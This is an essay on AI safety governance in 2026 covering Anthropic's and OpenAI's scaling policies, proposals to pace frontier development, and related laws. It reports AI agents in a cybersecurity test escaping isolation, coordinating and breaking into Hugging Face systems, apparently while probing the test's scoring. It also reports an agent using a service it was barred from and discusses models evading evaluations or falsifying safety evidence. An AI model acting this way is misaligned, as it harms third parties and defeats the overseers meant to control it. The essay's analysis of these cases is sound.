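Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels that required tighter security and stricter controls on use as models' capabilities became more dangerous. The levels were loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, which follow Asilomar's principle of matching containment to risk. If a model's abilities outpaced the protections, the policy required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

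OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use them. The safeguards required at that point include software that screens conversations for dangerous material, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic introduced these safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could release the model without a pause.

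Tests also had to come early enough. The 2023 policy called for a new round after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer between the effective compute at which a test would trigger a warning and the level at which a model would be dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore reach at most four times that level by the next, which was still below the danger level. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

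The design assumes that testers can measure a danger before it does harm, that a safeguard exists, and that the developer will accept the losses from stopping if there is none. The case of Opus 4 hardly tested the last two assumptions. Even a perfect test would leave much unknown. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* points out that a capability score is one input to a risk estimate, because the harm also depends on who uses a model and against which targets.

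### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the unconditional promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

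Invented numbers show when this reasoning works. Suppose a careful company has a 70% chance of building a dangerous system first, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival has the other 30%, with a 15% risk. The total risk is 8%:

(70% × 5%) + (30% × 15%) = 8%

A pause would let the careful company reduce its own risk to 2%. The total would rise to 11.1% if the pause also cut the company's chance of being first to 30%, but would drop to 7.2% if that chance fell only to 60%. Whether a pause helps depends on how much of its lead the company would lose and how careless its rivals are. Nobody knows either figure well, and every company has an incentive to think of itself as the careful one.

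Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every close competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close race against a company whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

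GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protection. The policy now also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, for the most capable models, to have outsiders review it. In one such review, METR found that the public August report understated Anthropic's research speed-up.

Critics cared more about the broken promise. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to change as it learned. But it also admits that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless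 rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

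This was a serious failure for a scheme built on testing, because a test for dangerous capability caused the harm it was supposed to help prevent. OpenAI learned what had happened only after the victim went public. There was no gap between the test result and the danger, and if-then commitments depend on having one.

OpenAI then changed how it trains and monitors its models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company cannot rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors frontier models in most settings, including whenever its own staff use them with tools. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

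OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it two days later but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

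On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached a public chatbot service it was not supposed to use. OpenAI paused more of its work. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had also shelved a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Company | What it halted | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models nearing release | Two weeks in August | Safety work after the break-in |
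| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August | Safety work after the break-in |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | From late September, with no fixed end | An agent got past network restrictions |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
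| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |

These decisions show that AI companies will sometimes stop for safety even when it hurts them commercially. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But most of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, and the company was rewriting its framework just as GPT-6.1 Astra approached the framework's highest level. Astra is still the clearest success for the original idea of stopping at a danger threshold, because internal tests led OpenAI to stop a release before the model could do harm outside the company.

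### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the wording changed over two weeks. In its prospectus of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In the 10 November filing, it based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

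Relying on expectations is sensible, because benchmark scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is finished. It also makes the decision hard to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how large a speed-up it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them.

The threshold has changed since February, when it was the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the comparison also includes the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. This raises the bar if progress in that period was faster than usual. But Anthropic can now also declare the threshold met because it expects such a doubling of pace, so it can act earlier.

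Four days before the filing, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from well below 2 to well above it. Someone could have kept waiting for a clear measurement or acted months earlier without one.

Earlier versions of the policy would have required Anthropic to pause unless the required safeguards were in place. The version in force in November instead calls for plans such as logging all critical AI development, searching those logs for suspicious behavior by people or AI systems, and doing ambitious security research. In the February version, Anthropic wrote that it could not guarantee the safety of AI this advanced by itself. It recommended that any developer at this level be able to resist even well-resourced attackers and show that its models do not have dangerous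 goals. It also warned that AI systems might by then be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, and might be able to falsify it. No company has an established safeguard against such falsification.

Companies increasingly propose to replace fixed lists of protections with a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it described matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power as an aspiration. Such documents are useful only if decision-makers understand them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce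 a coherent case that nobody fully understands. It proposes testing whether decision-makers can explain the argument, predict what would follow from it and say what would change their minds. The researchers have designed such tests but not yet tried them on real decisions.

Amodei announced the six-week delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

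Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The newsletter accepts that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The delay is also short, since six weeks is about a third of the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for data since 2023.

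### Was the break-in a warning?

Those who blamed misalignment for the July break-in and those who blamed poor security were both partly right. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why so many tried. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. They did not appear to be seeking lasting power, but they did pursue a goal by means that OpenAI had not authorised. OpenAI treats the episode as a problem of behaviour as well as security. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in October the company revised its public guidelines to make faithfulness to human intent their foundation, but said current models did not yet fully follow them.

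An event is evidence for a view only if it is more likely if the view is true than if it is false. If a break-in like this was twice as likely in a world where alignment is as hard as Carlsmith fears, his 40% probability for that premise would rise to 57%, and his original total from about 5% to about 7%. If agents trained to hack would probably have done the same in either case, the figures should not change.

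The aftermath is evidence about another of Carlsmith's premises, that people will fail to contain a disaster. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, outsiders investigated it and OpenAI stopped some of its work. If that lowered his probability for this premise from 40% to 30%, the total would fall back to about 5.5%. A single incident can make alignment look harder and human correction more likely, and leave the overall estimate almost unchanged. The response is only limited evidence that people can contain a disaster, because the agents were not trying to keep control of anything after OpenAI moved to contain them.

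Visible incidents are also a biased sample, because developers are more likely to catch clumsy systems than the kind Carlsmith fears most, which would behave well until it could win. Developers would learn mostly about carelessness from a long run of small, obvious failures. They would learn more about patient deception from evidence that a model had deliberately hidden its abilities, or had kept working against them after they ordered it to stop.

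### Can preventing small failures make a later one worse?

Some people hope for small disasters because these might frighten companies and governments into acting. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, use a similar idea in an argument against safety measures themselves. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before she falls and may die, while without it she might only break a few bones.

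They argue that AI could be in the same position. If a serious failure is certain, more powerful systems do more damage when they fail, and safety measures delay the first failure until systems are more powerful, then those measures make the expected outcome worse. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the Hugging Face break-in falls far short. The three philosophers present the argument partly as a puzzle, and they don't object to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't make the instruments more dangerous.

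If-then commitments tell a company when it may continue, which many other precautions don't do. OpenAI's safeguards prevented some misuse of GPT-6 Astra, but they also made it possible to release a model at the company's highest danger level.

One reply is that safety might improve faster than danger grows, preventing any serious failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this because every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. They compare near-perfect safety to hitting an ever smaller bullseye, whereas destruction doesn't require such precision. Powerful AI could also help with safety, but they think its abilities to protect and to harm would fluctuate, and a brief advantage for harm might be enough. They make the same points about measures that limit damage after a failure. These are good reasons to doubt that protection will be perfect, but they do not show that a serious failure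 is certain.

Another reply is that people learn from failures. The paper answers that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for each later climb too. It concedes that it has no decisive answer to someone who thinks a large first failure would end all climbing but a small one would not.

The argument depends heavily on what happens after the first failure. Suppose the harm from a failure doubles each year, from 1 in the first year to 16 in the fifth, and a safety measure cuts the chance of a failure each year from 50% to 25%. The table shows the expected harm over the five years with and without the measure.

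| What follows a failure | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Development ends | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Development continues | 15.5 | 7.8 |

If the first failure ends development, the measure does more harm than good, because it makes an early, mild failure less likely and a late, severe one more likely. If companies continue development after the first failure, the measure halves the harm. Events in 2026 fit the second case better, since OpenAI began releasing a more dangerous model seven weeks after the break-in. An accident that killed 10,000 people would provoke a much stronger reaction, but nobody can count on that reaction to stop development everywhere.

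Even if small failures are useful warnings, a company can look for them in well-isolated tests rather than let them happen to the public. It can then share what it finds and slow down when the results are bad.

### What the law requires before harm

Some safety measures are now legally required in the European Union. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10²⁵ computing operations in training. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The developer must also report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, and it can require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

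A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to model how their systems could cause large-scale harm, and to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. This comes close to an if-then commitment, although the companies largely define "acceptable" themselves.

In the United States, the rules come from individual states, including California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report before releasing a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027,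 imposes similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

SB 53 gives the promises in a developer's published framework some legal force, because the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore penalise a company for breaking a promise to pause that was still in its framework, but not simply for removing the promise first.

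## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development

If an AI company can rewrite its own promise to pause, it has a reason to do so whenever a rival keeps going. In 2026 a growing number of people inside and outside the AI companies therefore proposed that all frontier developers slow down together. They often called this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI capabilities improve. The proposals range from preparing the means for a slowdown to banning superintelligence worldwide.

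### From an employee letter to a treaty

The mildest proposal would not slow AI development yet. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories warn that automated research could advance AI faster than people can learn to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter calls for neither a stop nor a pause, so it needs no trigger or end date and binds nobody.

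OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By one count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees signed within a day, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Soares thought the wording was much too soft. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this badly about whether it would collapse. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people who agreed on the need to prepare, but not on the danger, could sign it.

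Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for more in September. He had opposed a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He changed his mind about speed because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

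Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

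In November Amodei proposed a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency would also hold back models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he did not say where those thresholds should be.

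The waiting period would restrain a fast developer more than a slow one. With a 90-day wait, a company that finishes a stronger model every six months can use each one for research for three months before the next arrives. If AI speeds up the work until a stronger model arrives every month, the company will never be able to use its three newest models for research. Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

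The AI Futures Project wants governments to control the pace of AI development for much longer. Its *AI 2040*, published in July, describes what the group thinks should happen, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In this scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a verified agreement in 2029 that prevents a runaway intelligence explosion. They hold AI at about the level of top human experts in the early 2030s, then pause until 2040 to improve alignment before allowing superintelligence. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

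Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a joint system of regulation as the most essential part of the plan. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also calls for more openness from AI companies and for power to be spread across more companies and countries. Life would still change very fast. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

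Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself, wants developers to slow down now. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warned in November of a high risk that AI systems would take control from humans within three years. He put the chance at roughly even if companies build AI as quickly and easily as they can, but acknowledged that no quantitative model or reference class supports this estimate. He does not expect technical obstacles to slow development. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "no evidence" of a slowdown in the next four years.

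In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano says he wants the companies to stop improving their methods until they can protect their models' weights and research secrets. A company that builds a dangerous system may want to hold it back, but this won't help if someone has already stolen it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, says alignment must also be ready before the pause ends. The difference matters because inspectors could test a company's security, but nobody has agreed on what would show that alignment is ready.

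Some proposals would ban superintelligence, at least for now. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Hinton and Bengio. The statement does not specify how to enforce the ban or determine when scientists agree. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban in Congress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

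In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest controls. Nobody would be allowed to have more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If a country built a forbidden data centre and diplomacy failed, they say, other countries should be prepared to destroy it. Colleagues at their institute drafted a similar treaty, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to track chips, limit training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The halt would last until people could develop superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) admits that this would give up America's lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

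### Why no company slows down alone

Developers face a collective action problem, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) defines as one where everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in their interest not to. The table shows this for two companies, using invented points to measure how good each outcome is for a company.

| | Rival slows | Rival continues |
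|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 points each | Company 1, rival 4 |
| Company continues | Company 4, rival 1 | 2 points each |

Both companies would rather slow together than race. But continuing earns each company 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival continues. So both continue, and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. Jones saw the same prisoner's dilemma in safety spending, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea to pacing after the July break-in.

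A government could change the result by punishing companies that break an agreement. Slowing is the better choice, whatever the rival does, if the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty exceeds one point. With a penalty of two points, the government has to catch more than half of violators.

Outside evaluators could help even without penalties, because each company could resume work once it learned that the other had cheated. Suppose the companies earn these points every month of a two-year agreement. A company that keeps its word earns 72. One that cheats for k months before the rival finds out and resumes earns:

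4k + 2(24 − k) = 48 + 2k

Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays secret for more than a year, so evaluators who would notice it within a few months could make the agreement stable. But this assumes that a secret lead brings only a few extra points each month. If a few months are enough to start an intelligence explosion, the cheater may not care what the rival does afterwards.

### What inspectors could and could not check

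Computing power is the easiest thing to verify. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the data centres that train frontier models use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could trace chip sales, count the chips at each site and look for undeclared sites.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The same hardware can train a new model, serve customers or run AI agents that do research, and a developer won't want a foreign inspector to read its code. Researchers have proposed devices that would record a chip's work without revealing the data, but no government has yet relied on them in an agreement with a party that had strong reasons to cheat.

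A limit on chips would also become less effective as training methods improved, so the draft treaty restricts research as well. But a better method may be a few lines of code or an idea in someone's head, and inspectors have no reliable way to find either. Plan A would have countries share research data, which would make cheating easier to notice but would also help them copy each other's methods.

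Evaluators inside a company can check things that satellites can't detect, such as whether staff ran the promised tests, when a training run began and what happened after an alarm. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. However, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that a law could stop an unwilling company from gaming its risk reports.

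Even with full access, evaluators could not confirm that a model is aligned, because the model may recognise their tests, as Christiano warned in a lecture (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). An agreement can therefore require companies to spend time on safety, and inspectors can check that they did, but nobody can yet certify that the time was enough.

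### The case against slowing down

President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News and the Associated Press reported, and he had already said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His reason, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, is that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the country that leads in AI gains a lasting economic and military advantage, slowing down could give China that advantage, and no later treaty would return it to the United States.

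Amodei shares part of this fear. He thinks American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, and a year's pause by American companies alone could erase it. So he wants to combine pacing with tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

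That combination makes an agreement harder to reach. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Chip controls may make a delay less risky for the United States, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the delay is about safety.

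LeCun has argued for years that if fear of AI leads to strict rules on research, power will be concentrated in a handful of companies that control a technology through which people get much of their information. He prefers open models that anyone can study and change. In the summer of 2026, a group of companies and researchers defended such models in an open letter, which Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei instead stressed the dangers of misuse and of authoritarian governments having powerful AI, and said that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Still, a slowdown is difficult to combine with unrestricted open releases, because nobody can make people who have already downloaded a model comply with it.

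Freedom Bunker reports a related objection from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam. He complains that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules and keep others out. Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller developers, which partly addresses the second complaint, but any that reached the frontier would face the full cost of complying.

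In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but does not think Amodei should be in charge of restraining it. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. This is a good argument against letting companies agree on the pace in private, but it is no reason to oppose a law that binds Anthropic too.

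Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society harder to damage, an approach they call resilience. It includes fixing insecure software, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and keeping ways to recover if a defence fails. They argue that restricting who can build AI concentrates power in a few organisations, whose failure would then affect everyone. They also expect the restrictions to fail eventually, as the cost of building any given model falls. Many resilience measures also help against human criminals and ordinary accidents, so people can support them without believing in superintelligence.

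Building resilience is the best alternative to slowing down if AI mostly makes familiar dangers worse. It is less convincing if an AI system could find weaknesses faster than people repair them, or could persuade the people responsible for the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will gain that much power while people still control how organisations use it. A slowdown would also give people more time to build resilience.

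### Does racing make anyone safer?

Rendall and colleagues argue that trying to win the race to superintelligence creates three dangers. The United States might lose. The race might cause a war, because military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and neither side could count the other's AI capabilities as it counts planes or missiles. And whichever country came first might lose control of what it had built. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing, so an American push to get there first could turn China into a competitor.

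The danger of losing control changes the payoffs. Suppose that if either company continues, there is some chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing, and that slowing together avoids it. A company that continues while its rival slows then expects:

4 × (1 − chance of catastrophe)

This is less than the 3 points from slowing together if the chance is above 25%. At Christiano's estimate of about 50%, a company does best by slowing if it trusts its rival to slow. If the rival continues, the danger is there either way, so the company does better by continuing too. Companies in this position mainly need reassurance that the other is slowing, which good evaluators could provide. At the roughly 10% that Carlsmith gave in 2022, companies are still tempted to cheat, so an agreement still needs penalties.

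Fear of China is also a weaker reason to race if China can steal the results. Lifland and colleagues expect China could probably steal the recipe for an American Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the model itself. In that case, racing would speed up both countries. Better security would protect America's lead and, as Christiano argues, make it possible to delay a dangerous model later.

There is still a case for keeping pace with China. A president who cares mainly about national power may prefer to race if the chance of catastrophe is small and the American lead would last. Mowshowitz thinks that lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that China would advance the frontier very far by itself. He asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every important developer joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause because of rivals or because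 he thinks the benefits of AI justify continuing even if rivals stopped.

### What governments and companies have agreed

By early December 2026, no agreement obliged any company to slow down. On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor could make it more useful than a promise alone if companies provide enough information and the public learns what the auditor finds.

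The United States and China took a smaller step after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Washington announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to Reuters. The channel could keep either country from mistaking an attack by a runaway AI system for an act of war by the other, but it does not limit AI development in either country or provide for inspections.

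The companies have mostly agreed to allow outside scrutiny. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. In June, OpenAI had also called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development when needed, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Competition continued despite these steps, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

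The November elections brought no immediate law. According to *AI's economic reckoning*, many senior Democrats had privately preferred before the elections to leave a bill on frontier AI to the next Congress, when they expected to control the House of Representatives. The party was also divided between its senior member on the House energy committee, who wanted to freeze data centre construction, and moderates, who wanted to keep building to stay ahead of China. At the end of November, Casar responded to Amodei's outline for a law by promoting the bill to ban superintelligence instead.

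### If dangerous AI comes in one year, in ten, or never

Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it would be too slow if dangerous AI arrived in 2027, or if it would fail if AI took longer. The table applies this test to each proposal and adds a third case, in which dangerous systems never arrive.

| Proposal | One year | Ten years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee letter | Probably too late | Helps if governments build the tools | Costs little |
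| Amodei's evaluators and law | Evaluators help, but the law may be late | Helps if regulators keep updating it | Moderate cost |
| Plan A | Too late without an earlier pause | Helps most if both countries comply | Long and costly delay |
| Christiano's pause | Helps if companies start at once | Better security lasts | Cost depends on when it ends |
| October 2025 statement | No way to enforce it | Helps only if it leads to laws | Could block safe and useful AI |
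| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Almost certainly not ready | Helps while countries obey it | Highest cost |
| Resilience | Limits some damage | Helps more, but may not be enough | Still useful |

A year is too short to negotiate and verify a treaty, so the strictest proposals offer little protection if the earliest date proves right. Christiano's pause could begin as soon as the main developers agreed to it. They would still have alignment work to finish, and if they made security the only condition for resuming, they might meet it before they knew how to control the next model.

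The proposals rank differently over ten years. A short pause in 2026 would do little about a system built in 2036 unless it led to lasting improvements in security and alignment. Plan A and the treaty would give governments power throughout the period, but both agreements would have to survive changes of president, better training methods and a growing temptation to cheat. Amodei's law has an advantage because an agency could adjust its thresholds as models improved, though an agency that lacked enough expertise or was controlled by the companies could adjust them badly.

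If dangerous AI never arrives, rules that depend on measured capability do less harm than fixed bans. Regulators would find no dangerous capabilities and so would have no reason to block models on those grounds, although companies would still pay for the tests. The treaty would restrict chips and research from the start, and countries might not learn for decades that they had given up medicines and other benefits unnecessarily.

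Evaluators, better security and work on ways to verify an agreement are reasonably useful for all three dates, and they are the easiest measures to justify to people who disagree about the danger. They are not enough for anyone who thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In that case, Plan A's 2029 agreement would come about two years late. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause first, followed by the international agreement.
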